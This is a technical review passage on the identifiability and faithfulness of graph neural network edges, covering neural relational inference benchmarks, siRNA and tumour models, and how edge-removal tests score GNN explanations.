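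Liu and colleagues fitted recordings of epileptic seizures with four different sets of building blocks for L and Φ. One set includes a constant in both functions, so a constant pull from a neighbour can cancel a constant drift. The condition then fails, and the data cannot determine the pairwise interactions. The theorem also covers a simpler interaction than the one in their model. Its loss function uses Φ(X_j), which depends only on the sender, while the model uses Φ(X_j − X_i).

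The seizure recordings show that models with nearly the same prediction error can differ in their individual edges. Across 22 patients, the median normalised error was between 2.293% and 2.296% for all four sets of building blocks. Yet in the patient that Liu and colleagues examine in detail, the four interaction matrices differed visibly. The overall direction of influence was more stable. In 15 of the 22 patients, all four fits showed the region where seizures begin influencing the rest of the brain more than the reverse.

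Leaving out each particle's own drift can distort the inferred edges. In simulations of particles with drift, a method without a drift term fitted the drift as interaction and recovered a distorted graph, while the method with the term recovered a graph consistent with the true one. When there was no drift, the method with the term estimated a drift close to zero, so including it did no harm.

*A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* (Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi, 2026) describes a layer that gives an importance score to each node instead of each pair. The score sets how far the node keeps its own features instead of taking values from the graph around it. The paper proves that the layer's feature-mixing matrix determines the scores and the accompanying graph filter, up to a common scale. This makes the scores faithful to the layer but not identifiable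 from data, because two networks with different mixing matrices could still make the same predictions.

### A tumour model that sums its pairs last

One way to stop the node update from undoing a shift is to omit the update. Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation*, argue that their model, GITIII-scale, is interpretable partly because it has no node update. The model has 2.3 billion parameters, was trained on 4.25 million cells, and predicts how a cell's gene activity differs from the average for its cell type, based on the 49 nearest cells.

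The model first builds a vector for each pair of cells from the gene activity of both, the distance between them and whether they touch. For each gene g, it turns this vector into a value V and an attention weight α, and the weights add up to 1 across the neighbours. The influence of neighbour j on cell i is their product, and the prediction is the sum of the influences:

I_ij^(g) = α_ij^(g) · V_ij^(g)

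ẑ_i^(g) = Σ_j I_ij^(g)

The influence tensor contains one of these numbers for each combination of receiver, neighbour and gene. Xiao and colleagues argue that each number can be read as a neighbour's share of the prediction, because the model computes it from the two cells before any summing and applies no non-linear function afterwards.

The sum is exact, so the tensor is faithful to this part of the model. The average correlation with measured gene activity was 0.1902, slightly below the 0.1934 for a second output that lets the pairs affect one another. However, each entry depends on more than the two cells in the pair, because each attention weight depends on the other neighbours. If two neighbours have equal weights and one has a value of 4, its influence is 2. Adding a third neighbour with the same weight lowers that to 1.33.

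The values can still shift under this design because the training loss does not penalise it. The loss measures the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity across cells of the same type, plus a small error term computed after both have been standardised. Neither changes when every prediction rises by the same amount. Suppose two neighbours have weights of one half and values of 4 and −2, so their influences are 2 and −1. Adding 10 to every value makes the influences 7 and 4. This raises the prediction from 1 to 11, but every other cell's prediction also rises by 10, so the loss does not change. The loss therefore cannot determine whether the second neighbour raises or lowers the gene's activity.

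The data cannot determine a constant added to every value, even if the number of neighbours varies, because the attention weights always add up to 1. They cannot determine the scale either, because doubling every value leaves the loss unchanged. A normalisation could fix both. For example, actual deviations average zero within a cell type, so the predictions could be required to average zero too and to have the same spread as the measurements. Even then, if two cell types always occurred together in fixed proportions, the data could not determine how much each contributed to their joint effect.

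The paper's case study does little to test the influence tensor. Xiao and colleagues looked for the signalling pathway most closely associated with a growth marker in blood-vessel cells, and the top result is already a drug target. But they found it by fitting the marker gene's measured activity to a database of known signals. The tensor supplied only the curve for how signals weaken with distance, and the model's prediction errors set the weight of each cell. The pathway's strength had a correlation of 0.23 with the marker, which accounts for about 5% of the marker's variation.

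### Relations that never occur in training

Data also cannot determine an interaction that never appears in the training examples. Khodagholi and Yousefi examined this in a GNN for small interfering RNA (siRNA), short double-stranded molecules that silence a chosen gene. Chemists modify both strands, antisense and sense, and the network predicts how well the modified molecule works. They point out that a good overall score does not establish that an explanation is faithful, that training constrained a dependence, or that a prediction matches a measured effect.

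The network's nodes are the building blocks of the two strands, and it has eight edge types. Six represent links along a strand, which are either one of two known chemical kinds or unresolved, with a separate type for each direction. The other two represent matched and mismatched pairs across the strands. Each edge type has its own weight matrix in each of the two rounds of message passing. The training data recorded every link along the strands as unresolved, so the four edge types for known links never occurred, and their 8,192 weights had no effect on any training prediction.

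These weights are a real example of the rigid rod from the first section, whose strength was left over from its random starting value. Khodagholi and Yousefi proved that the training predictions are the same for any values of the weights, then confirmed it by changing the weights, which left every training prediction identical to the last bit. Predictions for 1,839 measurements for another gene changed by at most 0.0033, on a scale where 1 is complete silencing. These small changes altered which five molecules the model ranked highest in 15 of 102 cases. A second version of the network uses a shared matrix for link types absent from training, and its top five never changed.

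The authors also asked which interactions between modifications the network could represent at all. Here an interaction is the effect of modifying both strands beyond the sum of the separate effects:

I = μ_11 − μ_10 − μ_01 + μ_00

The first subscript of μ, the measured response, is 1 if the antisense strand is modified, and the second is 1 if the sense strand is modified. The interaction is a property of the response, not a message between nodes, but a model can get it wrong for a similar reason. If the input encoding makes two modifications look identical, the model must predict the same interaction for both. If the true interactions are 1 and 2, its best single prediction is 1.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. More training cannot reduce this error.

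The test panel combined 15 versions of the antisense strand with 11 of the sense strand, giving 165 molecules and 140 interactions. Before training, the network's software had set 44 of its 93 input features to zero because no training example used them. This merged the 165 molecules into 90 groups with identical inputs, so the predicted interactions could vary in only 72 independent directions. As a result, the error could not fall below 0.009980, which is 14.63% of the error from predicting no interaction anywhere.

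The network's error was 0.068335, slightly worse than the 0.068205 from predicting zero every time. Restoring the missing features and retraining removed the floor completely but reduced the error by only 0.000017, so the floor was not the main problem. The encoding could now distinguish the modifications, but the training examples still contained nothing the network could use to learn about them. Adding 200 molecules with the relevant chemistry to the training set didn't consistently improve the results either.

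A separate model of RNA splicing had no floor, because its encoding kept all 3,696 measured sequences distinct. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the individual measurements but only 0.46 with the interactions, so a model can predict outcomes well and still predict interactions much less accurately.

Khodagholi and Yousefi also trained a version of the siRNA network that passes no messages. Wherever the original uses a neighbour's state, this version uses the receiver's own, so a node still has information about how many edges of each type it has but none about what is at the other end. The table gives the mean squared errors for models trained without the largest source of data, with a constant prediction for comparison:

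| Test data | With messages | Without messages | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 0.0641 | 0.0625 | 0.0571 |
| Another gene (APP) | 0.1631 | 0.1637 | 0.1810 |
| Separate set of 118 molecules | 0.1191 | 0.1221 | 0.1587 |
| The 140 interactions | 0.068335 | 0.068281 | 0.068205 |

Passing messages made almost no difference and slightly worsened the results in two of the four tests. An auditor could describe the network's messages perfectly and still learn nothing about RNA, because a network without them predicts about as well. The comparison doesn't rule out interactions between parts of the molecule, because both versions end with a layer that combines all the nodes and can use information from different positions together without messages.

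## Do networks that infer a graph find the right one?

Most of the GNNs described so far received their edges as input. For basketball players or brain regions, the interacting pairs may be unknown, so a network has to estimate the graph from recorded behaviour. In simulations, where the interactions are known, researchers can count how many inferred edges are correct.

The best-known method is neural relational inference (NRI), which Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*. NRI jointly trains an encoder that infers a graph from objects' trajectories and a decoder that uses the graph to predict how the objects move. The training data don't include the true edges, so the encoder learns them only to the extent that they help the decoder predict their motion.

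### From trajectories to a graph and back

The input is one trajectory per object, such as its position and velocity at 49 successive times. The encoder is a GNN that connects every object to every other, and it works in four steps:

1. It turns each trajectory into a vector.
2. For each pair, it combines the two objects' vectors into a pair vector.
3. For each object, it sums the pair vectors that arrive and computes a new object vector, which now depends on all the trajectories.
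4. For each pair, it combines the two new object vectors into one score per edge type.

The last two steps help distinguish two balls joined by a spring from two that move together because both are attached to a third ball. The first pair vector contains only the two balls' trajectories, so it has no information about the third.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the types "no edge" and "spring", scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. NRI then samples a graph. Training has to measure how a small change in a score affects the predicted motion, which is impossible if each edge jumps between present and absent. NRI therefore samples a softened choice:

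z_ij = softmax( (h_ij + g) / τ )

Here h_ij holds the scores, g is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the two scores are 0.4 and 1.2 after the noise is added. At a temperature of 1, the spring gets a weight of 0.69. At 0.1, it gets 0.9997, which is almost a definite choice.

The decoder has a separate message network f_k for each edge type k. It weights their outputs by z, sums the messages and predicts the change in each object's state:

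m_ij = Σ_k z_ij,k f_k(x_i, x_j)

x̂_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + f_v( Σ_j m_ij )

The designer can fix one type to send no message, so that it means "no edge". Training adjusts both networks to maximise

L = E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL[ q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ]

The first term measures prediction accuracy. Apart from a constant, it is the negative squared error, scaled by a fixed variance and averaged over sampled graphs. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over edge types and p is the prior, the distribution the designer assumes before seeing any data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero when they agree. If there are two edge types and the prior makes them equally likely, the divergence for a pair is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the encoder is certain of the pair's type. Certainty therefore improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than that.

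The prior can also favour sparse graphs. For recordings of people walking, Kipf and colleagues gave "no edge" a prior probability of 0.91 and each of three other edge types 0.03. For each pair, this prior adds 0.09 to the training loss if the network assigns probability 1 to "no edge", and 3.5 if it assigns probability 1 to any other type.

Neither term refers to the true graph. *GraIP* (2026), a benchmarking framework, classifies NRI as an inverse problem, in which a model searches for a graph that lets it reproduce the data. More than one graph may make this possible.

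The decoder can also ignore the graph. An object moves at almost constant velocity over a single time step, so a decoder that disregards every edge loses little accuracy. Kipf and colleagues had the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own outputs, so that the errors from ignoring the edges build up. The separate network for each edge type is also meant to discourage the decoder from ignoring the graph.

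### What the original model recovered

Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on three simulated systems: particles joined by springs, charged particles, and Kuramoto oscillators, which pull one another's rhythms into step. Each pair of particles or oscillators had a spring or a coupling with a probability of one half. Every pair of charges interacted, and the model had to separate attraction from repulsion. Guessing would therefore be right about half the time in all three systems. The table gives the percentage of edges each method classified correctly:

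| System | Objects | Correlation of trajectories | NRI | Encoder trained on true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Springs | 10 | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charges | 5 | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Charges | 10 | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators | 5 | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Oscillators | 10 | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

The method is best known for its spring result, but its results for ten charges and ten oscillators are more informative. An encoder trained on the true edges classified about 95% of the charge pairs correctly, so the trajectories contained enough information to classify nearly every pair. Most of the errors made by the encoder trained only on prediction therefore came from how it was trained.

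Researchers have since extended NRI to graphs that change over time, mixed kinds of interaction, directed edges and sparse graphs, according to *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026).

### Accurate predictions from wrong graphs

With five charged particles, NRI got about one edge in six wrong, yet its prediction error after one step was 1.05 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.04 × 10⁻³ for a decoder trained on the true graph. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles barely affect each other, so confusing attraction with repulsion adds little error. The gap was wider after 20 steps, at 7.06 × 10⁻³ against 5.71 × 10⁻³. A longer prediction makes wrong edges easier to detect, but its error still doesn't show how many there are.

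In the walking data, the nodes were 31 body joints. Using the skeleton as the graph gave poor predictions. NRI instead learned an edge type that mostly linked one hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. People swing their arms in coordination, so one hand's position helps predict the other's, although neither hand moves the other.

*Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) shows the sharpest conflict between prediction and recovering the graph. Each pair of its five particles could have up to three interactions at once: a spring of zero natural length, a spring of finite length, and an electric force. NRI needs eight edge types to cover the combinations. The factorised version infers a separate graph for each interaction, and a simplified "sigmoid" version replaces sampled edges with numbers between 0 and 1.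 A pair counts as correct only if all three interactions are right, so guessing scores 12.5%.

| Model | Pairs correct (%) | Error after 20 steps (× 10⁻⁵) | Error with the true graph (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRI | 57.9 | 29.1 | 3.43 |
| Factorised | 63.3 | 26.8 | 2.44 |
| Sigmoid | 45.1 | 19.3 | 2.28 |

The sigmoid model made the most accurate predictions, even though its graph was the least accurate. It identified the other two interactions well but got the finite springs right only 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its edges can take any value between 0 and 1, so they may have carried other useful information about the pair.

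Webb and colleagues also found that an encoder can use the graph to store information about the trajectories. Five particles have 20 directed edges, so with eight types per edge the graph can hold 60 bits. The decoder can then reconstruct the motion it is supposed to predict, even if the edges carry no information about forces. To prevent this, Webb and colleagues gave the encoder the first half of each trajectory and had the decoder predict the second half. Without that change, edge accuracy often stayed at chance.

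### Does the true graph predict best?

One possible defense of these methods is that they infer wrong graphs only because training stops short of the best solution. The last column of the table supports this, since every decoder was far more accurate with the true graph. Pan, Shi and Dokmanić (2023) tested the idea in *A Graph Dynamics Prior for Relational Inference*. They simulated diffusion on a random graph of 20 nodes, then distorted the graph by flipping a share of its edges at random, removing edges that were present and adding ones that were absent. They trained a new decoder on each distorted graph, repeating the training ten times per graph. The error generally rose with the share of flipped edges, both for NRI's decoder and for their own.

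This is good evidence that a randomly damaged graph predicts worse than the true one, but weaker evidence about the graphs that training finds, because training selects for low error. Twenty nodes form 190 pairs, and there are more than 10²⁵ ways to flip 19 of them. A sample of these graphs could predict poorly on average even if some of them predicted almost perfectly. The experiment also covers only one small system with simple linear dynamics.

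If each of the two edge types has its own message network, a model with a completely wrong graph can predict as well as one with the true graph. Swapping the two labels and the two networks together leaves the predictions unchanged, but the model then reports an edge wherever there is none and no edge wherever there is one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and score either the inferred graph or its complement, whichever is closer to the true graph. An auditor who doesn't have the true graph would need another reason to choose between them, such as an expectation that edges are rare.

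Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference*, found a case in which the true graph did not predict best. Their model, NOGI, learns one matrix of edge weights for the whole dataset. They compared it with a version that used the true edges, all with a weight of 1, on four simulated systems of 100 nodes. The learned weights gave a lower root-mean-square error on all four, for instance 0.0013 against 0.0033 for oscillators. These weights ranked the true edges almost perfectly, so their advantage probably came from the freedom to adjust each edge's strength. On springs, however, the true graph had the lower mean absolute error.

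The same comparison included MTGNN, a general forecasting model that learns a graph to use in its predictions. It had the lowest root-mean-square error, 0.0027, on a model of gene regulation, but its graph ranked true edges above non-edges no more often than chance. A model can therefore have a low error without having found the true graph, even if the true graph predicts best in most systems.

### Observations too far apart

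Suppose node 1 influences node 2, node 2 influences node 3, and there are no other interactions. Write the dynamics as dx/dt = Mx, where the entries of M for these two influences are 1 and the rest are 0. Over an interval δ, the state changes to

x(t + δ) = ( I + Mδ + M²δ²/2 + … ) x(t)

The M² term contains influences that travel along two edges, so node 1 affects node 2 with strength δ and node 3 with strength δ²/2. If δ is 0.1, the direct influence is 0.1 and the indirect one is a negligible 0.005. If δ is 2, both are 2, and a decoder that makes one update per observation needs an edge from node 1 to node 3 to predict node 3 correctly. That edge accurately describes how the model makes its prediction, even though the system has no direct connection between the two nodes.

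NOGI avoids the extra edge by using the graph to compute each node's rate of change at every instant. A numerical solver adds up these changes between observations, so indirect influence arises from the direct edges. Sun and colleagues compared this with a version that makes a single update, on networks of 100 nodes. They scored each graph by AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of true edges among the top-ranked pairs, with 1 as a perfect score. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs:

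| System | Observations kept | Continuous time | Single update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | all | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Springs | every 50th | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| Oscillators | all | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Oscillators | every 10th | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.83 ± 0.29 |

The spring result supports the explanation. The oscillator result adds little, because the difference of 0.06 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The scores also do not show whether the false edges join nodes two steps apart, as the explanation predicts.

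Other design choices mattered more. When Sun and colleagues used NRI's softened sampling to draw the graph, the score for springs fell to 0.34, even when every observation was available. The score for oscillators fell to 0.04 when messages depended only on the sender, because the pull between two oscillators depends on the difference between them.

Longer intervals can make recovery easier or harder. Pan and colleagues measured AUC, the percentage of the time that a true edge ranks above a non-edge. On one network of 50 nodes joined by springs, doubling the interval reduced NRI's AUC from 98 to 68. On a network of oscillators, quadrupling it raised the AUC from 82 to 96, though the results varied widely between runs. In a system that moves in discrete steps, a direct edge can disappear at an interval of two steps and reappear at three. Over two steps, node i's influence reaches its neighbours'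 neighbours but may miss its neighbour j. Over three, it can go from i to j, back to i and on to j again.

Noise can also stop a model from recovering a graph that it recovers perfectly from clean data. On simulated neurons, NOGI's AUPRC was 1.00 without noise, but it failed to recover the graph at every noise level that Sun and colleagues tried, the lowest of which had a thousandth of the signal's power. Two competing methods also failed.

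Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In Sun and colleagues' tests, NRI ranked the edges between ten oscillators little better than chance. They attribute this to NRI inferring a new graph for every trajectory, when all the trajectories in their benchmark share one. The result therefore does not overturn the 2018 figures, which came from a task that suited NRI.

### Agents nobody observed

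Like the hidden magnet in the first section, an unobserved agent can lead an encoder to infer an edge between two agents that don't affect each other. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, measured the damage in systems with five visible agents and between one and five hidden ones. Their method, SIHA, first reconstructs the missing trajectories from the visible ones and then runs NRI on the completed set. It uses the inferred graph to improve the reconstruction, and repeats. The table gives the percentage of edges between visible agents that each method got right:

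| System | NRI, 1 hidden | NRI, 5 hidden | SIHA, 1 hidden | SIHA, 5 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 89.7 | 68.8 | 99.7 | 93.1 |
| Charges | 71.4 | 59.0 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
| Oscillators | 85.0 | 58.3 | 91.8 | 68.5 |

Most of SIHA's advantage comes from the initial reconstruction. With five hidden agents in the springs system, NRI already scored 93.0% after that step, before the inferred graph was used. Scores for edges between two hidden agents remained close to chance, at 57.0% for springs and under 52% for the other two systems.

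SIHA also requires complete trajectories during training, including those of agents that will later be hidden. This works for a robot that drops out of camera view, but not for a species that no survey has recorded. When Gong and colleagues removed this supervision, the reconstructions and the inferred graphs became much worse.

Lower prediction error again did not reliably indicate a more accurate graph. With five hidden charges, NRI predicted the visible agents slightly better than SIHA (an error of 3.3 × 10⁻³ against 3.6 × 10⁻³) but inferred a less accurate graph.

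Entities that appear or disappear over time cause a related problem. *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (2026) cites a finding that existing NRI designs assume every entity is present at every time step.

### Does the decoder use the graph it receives?

All of these scores compare the inferred graph with the system, so they measure whether the graph is true. Whether it is faithful depends on whether the decoder uses it. An encoder trained on the true edges could pass a perfect graph to a decoder that doesn't use it, and a decoder can depend heavily on a false graph, for example when the encoder stores trajectories in the edges.

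The original NRI experiments provide indirect evidence on this question. Kipf and colleagues trained a decoder that receives no inferred edges and connects every pair of objects in the same way. On springs, its error after 20 steps was about 300 times NRI's. The encoder had not seen those 20 steps, so NRI's decoder must have got useful information from the graph. On charges, the error without inferred edges was only about 30% higher than NRI's.

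On basketball data, NRI predicted no better than the version without inferred edges. One of its edge types mostly linked the ball and the ball handler to the other players, which Kipf and colleagues consider an important part of the play. The pattern is plausible, but the prediction results give no evidence that the decoder relied on it.

A direct test would be to replace the inferred graph in the trained model, keep the decoder's weights and the objects' starting states fixed, and measure how much the predicted motion changes. The predictions should cover many steps, since even a decoder that uses its edges may show almost no effect after one. One suitable replacement is the graph that the encoder inferred for a different trajectory, because it has the kind of edges the decoder was trained on. If the predictions stay the same, the decoder is not using the graph. The auditor can also change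 one edge at a time to find which ones matter, although the result depends on how the edge is removed.

Pan and colleagues' flipping experiment differs from this test because they trained a new decoder for every distorted graph. Their result shows how useful each graph is to a decoder that can adapt to it, whereas keeping the decoder fixed shows how an existing model uses its own graph. *FORCE* (2026) describes a video model that allows this kind of intervention. The model infers a continuous relation for each pair of objects and computes the force between them from coefficients that a user can overwrite.

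Even if a decoder uses its inferred edges, those edges may encode only distance. *AIM* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates cloth, rope and other soft objects as particles. Its candidate pairs are particles that are currently close together and pairs that the model kept from the previous step. The model gives each candidate pair a confidence between 0 and 1, sets it to zero if it is below 0.5, and multiplies the pair's messages by the result. This should help when a fold brings distant parts of a cloth together or stretching pulls connected parts apart. But the model computes the confidence partly from the distance between the two particles, and a pair can become a candidate only if its particles were close at some point.

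One way to control for proximity is to reassign the same weights by distance, giving the largest to the closest pairs. If the predictions are just as accurate, the original assignment added nothing useful beyond proximity. If they get worse, the original assignment carried other information, though not necessarily the true mechanical connections. This control tests only the weights, but AIM also puts a learned description of each pair into the message itself.

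Overall accuracy cannot replace this control. AIM's tracking error on future motion was 20% lower than that of PhysTwin, which fits a physical model to each object. But AIM also has a separate channel that shares information across the whole object, and that channel could have produced the improvement.

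## What does an edge-removal test measure?

Replacing a model's entire graph shows whether the model uses the graph. To find out which edges matter, auditors usually remove a few and record how the prediction changes. Researchers also use this test to score explanations of GNNs, and many explanation methods themselves remove or weaken edges. However, there are several ways to remove an edge, and they can give different results for the same edge.

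### How edges get their scores

An explanation method of this kind takes a trained network, keeps its weights fixed, and scores each edge of the input graph by its importance to one prediction. The simplest method is occlusion, which removes an edge e, runs the network again and takes the difference:

Occ(e) = Φ(G) − Φ(G without e)

Here Φ(G) is the network's score for the class it predicted on graph G. An edge gradient is the rate at which this score changes as an edge's weight ω moves away from 1, its value in the original graph. Computing the gradients doesn't require a separate run for every edge.

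GNNExplainer, an influential method from 2019, adjusts all the edge weights together. It searches for a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the quantity it minimises as

CE(ŷ, Φ(G_ω)) + α Σ_e ω_e + β H(ω)

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network still makes its original prediction ŷ on the weighted graph. The second term penalizes every edge that stays. The third, the entropy of the mask, is highest when the weights are 0.5 and zero when they are all 0 or 1, so it pushes each edge towards being either kept or removed. The final weights are the scores. GNNExplainer therefore looks for a small part of the graph that is sufficient for the prediction, but its objective does not test whether that part is necessary.

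GraphMask, from 2021, learns a function that determines from the current states of two neighbouring nodes whether a layer can drop the edge between them, as described in *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021). An edge can therefore stay in the first round of message passing and disappear in the second, which a single mask for the whole network cannot express. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far such an explanation can depart from the model's predictions. The bound grows with the size of the network's weights and with how much dropping the edges changes the neighbours' states. Because it gives only the maximum departure, it doesn't show how faithful a particular explanation is.

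### When the scores agree

For a network with one linear layer, the three simpler methods give nearly the same results. If a node's score is the sum of contributions of 3, −1 and 0 from its neighbours, occlusion and edge gradients both assign those values to the edges. He et al. prove that the best mask for GNNExplainer's original objective, without the penalties, keeps the edges with positive contributions. In this example, that mask keeps the first edge and drops the second, and the size penalty then removes the third.

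The mask assigns zero both to edges that are evidence against the prediction and to edges that make no difference to it. He and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. To distinguish opposing edges from irrelevant ones, they ran GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target and subtracted the second mask from the first. The resulting scores had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to the edge gradients, where 1 means that the two sets of scores are proportional.

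With more layers, the scores can disagree even in a linear network, because the network uses each edge more than once. Take two nodes that start at 3 and −1. In each round, each node adds ω times the other's state to its own. After two rounds, the first node's state is

3 − 2ω + 3ω²

This is 4 with the edge and 3 without it, so occlusion gives the edge a score of 1. The gradient at ω = 1 is 4. Below ω = 1/3 the gradient is negative, so a mask trained to raise the score would end up keeping the edge if its weight started above 1/3 and dropping the edge if its weight started below.

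Gradients and occlusion agree again if the edge has a separate weight in each round. Removing the edge from either round alone lowers the final state from 4 to 2, a drop of 2, and the gradient for each weight is also 2. He et al. prove that this layer-by-layer agreement always holds for linear GNNs. Their proof does not cover GraphMask's learned decisions, although those also apply to one layer at a time.

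Their theorem about GNNExplainer on deeper networks requires that an edge's gradient keep the same sign for every weight between 0 and 1. If it does, the mask follows that sign. To see how often this holds, they trained three kinds of GNN with one to five layers on eight datasets. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The masks still resembled the positive gradients to some extent, but the theorem doesn't explain this resemblance for graph classification, which is the task in most of the edge-removal experiments below.

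### Two fidelity scores and several meanings

Fidelity scores put numbers on necessity and sufficiency. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, define the two usual ones. Write p(G) for the probability that the network gives to a class on graph G, and S for the explanation:

fid₊ = average of | p(G) − p(G without S) |

fid₋ = average of | p(G) − p(S alone) |

A high fid₊ means the explanation is necessary, and a low fid₋ means it is sufficient. If the probability is 0.9 on the whole graph, 0.3 without the explanation and 0.8 on the explanation alone, fid₊ is 0.6 and fid₋ is 0.1.

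Other papers use the same labels for other quantities. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Sun, Li and Dong, 2025) swaps Fid⁺ and Fid⁻, so its Fid⁺ concerns the explanation alone. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses Fid⁻ for the accuracy that remains when the network receives only the selected features, so a high value is good. Papers also differ in which class they use. Amara and colleagues use the true label, but the predicted class is more useful for an audit, because the model may be wrong and the auditor wants to know why.

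### One edge, three removals

Even with a fixed formula, "G without S" is ambiguous. Suppose a node averages three messages, 1, 1 and 4, which gives 2. An auditor can delete an edge, set its message to zero, or replace the message with the average one, which is 2:

| Removal | Third edge (message 4) | First edge (message 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the edge | 1 | 2.5 |
| Set its message to zero | 0.67 | 1.67 |
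| Replace it with the average message | 1.33 | 2.33 |

All three ways of removing the third edge lower the result, by 1, 1.33 and 0.67. For the first edge, the direction of the change depends on the method. Deleting the edge raises the result, which suggests that the edge was holding the average down, but setting its message to zero lowers the result, which suggests the opposite. This is because the node averages the zero with the other messages, as it would any low value, instead of leaving it out.

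Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, study the first two kinds of removal. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero. They prove that both give the same prediction if every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of an average.
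- The factor that multiplies each remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist.

GIN, a GNN that adds up its messages without weighting them, meets both conditions. GCN scales each message according to how many edges its two nodes have, and GATv2 uses attention weights that add up to 1 across a node's neighbours. In both networks, deleting one edge changes how much the others count. The same happens with the average in the example, where each of the two remaining messages counts for a half after deletion but only a third after suppression. When an edge is deleted, part of its measured effect therefore comes from the change in the other messages' weights.

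### Each test favours its own kind of explanation

To find out how much this matters in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks with two to five layers on four synthetic and five real graph-classification datasets. They ranked each graph's edges in two ways using Integrated Gradients, which raises a gate on every edge from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradients along the way. For the first ranking, they applied the gate before the network computes its scaling factors or attention weights, so closing it resembles deletion. For the second, they applied the gate to the finished message, so closing it resembles suppression. They then removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in each ranking, by deletion and by suppression, and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell.

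On the nine GIN datasets, deletion and suppression agreed to within 0.00001, as the theorem requires. The table shows 6 of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and network among GCN and GATv2. Each number is the lead of the ranking whose construction matches the test, so a negative number means that the other ranking did better:

| Dataset and network | Lead when the test deletes edges | Lead when the test suppresses messages |
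|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes (synthetic), GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules), GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| Reddit-Binary (discussions), GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 |
| BACE (molecules), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist (synthetic), GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic), GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

In 9 of the 11 combinations, each ranking did best on the test that matched how it was built. A benchmark that uses only one kind of removal can therefore favour methods built with that kind. In the other two combinations, the last rows of the table, the suppression-based ranking did better on both tests.

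Smaller choices also changed the results. Measuring the predicted class's margin over the other classes, instead of its own score, lowered the count from nine to eight. Removing both directions of an edge together raised it from nine to all 11, because removing only one still lets messages pass the other way. Direction can also matter before the audit, when the network is trained. Sun, Li and Dong compared networks trained on directed graphs with networks trained after the usual step of making every edge run both ways. On a synthetic dataset where direction matters, keeping it raised the AUC of GNNExplainer's edge scores from 0.793 to 0.914. Each preparation produced a different network, so the gain may come partly from the network rather than the explanation.

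GNNExplainer was less consistent in the tests by Di Mauro and colleagues. A fixed GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under deletion and suppression in 7 of the 11 combinations, but versions built for each kind of removal did best on their matching tests in only 4. A more basic problem is that repeated runs on the same graph often produced only weakly correlated rankings, and longer training did not stabilize them. An auditor who runs the method once may report edges that it would not select on a second run.

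These comparisons involve rankings from the same method, so they don't show whether the order of different explainers would change. Amara and colleagues' results suggest it would. They compared explainers and simple baselines on six datasets, once taking edges out of the graph and once setting their weights to zero, and the top three differed on all but one dataset. Taking edges out also reduced the number of nodes, which may account for some of the difference.

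Deletion is the right way to test what the model would predict if a relation did not exist. Suppression shows how a message affects the model's prediction when the rest of the graph is unchanged, so it is the more direct test of whether the message is faithful to the model.

### The cut graph is unlike anything in training

After any kind of removal, a change in the network's prediction could also reflect an unfamiliar input instead of lost information, because a network trained on whole molecules may behave unpredictably on a fragment. Amara and colleagues describe a network that classifies molecules as toxic or not. It represented the explanations of toxic molecules more like non-toxic molecules and classified them as non-toxic, even though they were valid toxic fragments.

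They also tested the objection on synthetic graphs that contain either a small grid or a house shape, where the task is to tell which. They removed edges in the worst possible order, starting with those outside the shapes. The network's accuracy fell, even though these edges don't affect the correct answer. Wrong explanations can even get better fidelity scores than correct ones. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, reversing the annotated explanation, so that the least important edges ranked first, gave by far the best sufficiency score.

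Neither result proves that the test was wrong about the model. If accuracy falls without the background edges, the trained network does depend on them in some way. But the score cannot show whether the network uses an edge as evidence or merely needs it to work normally.

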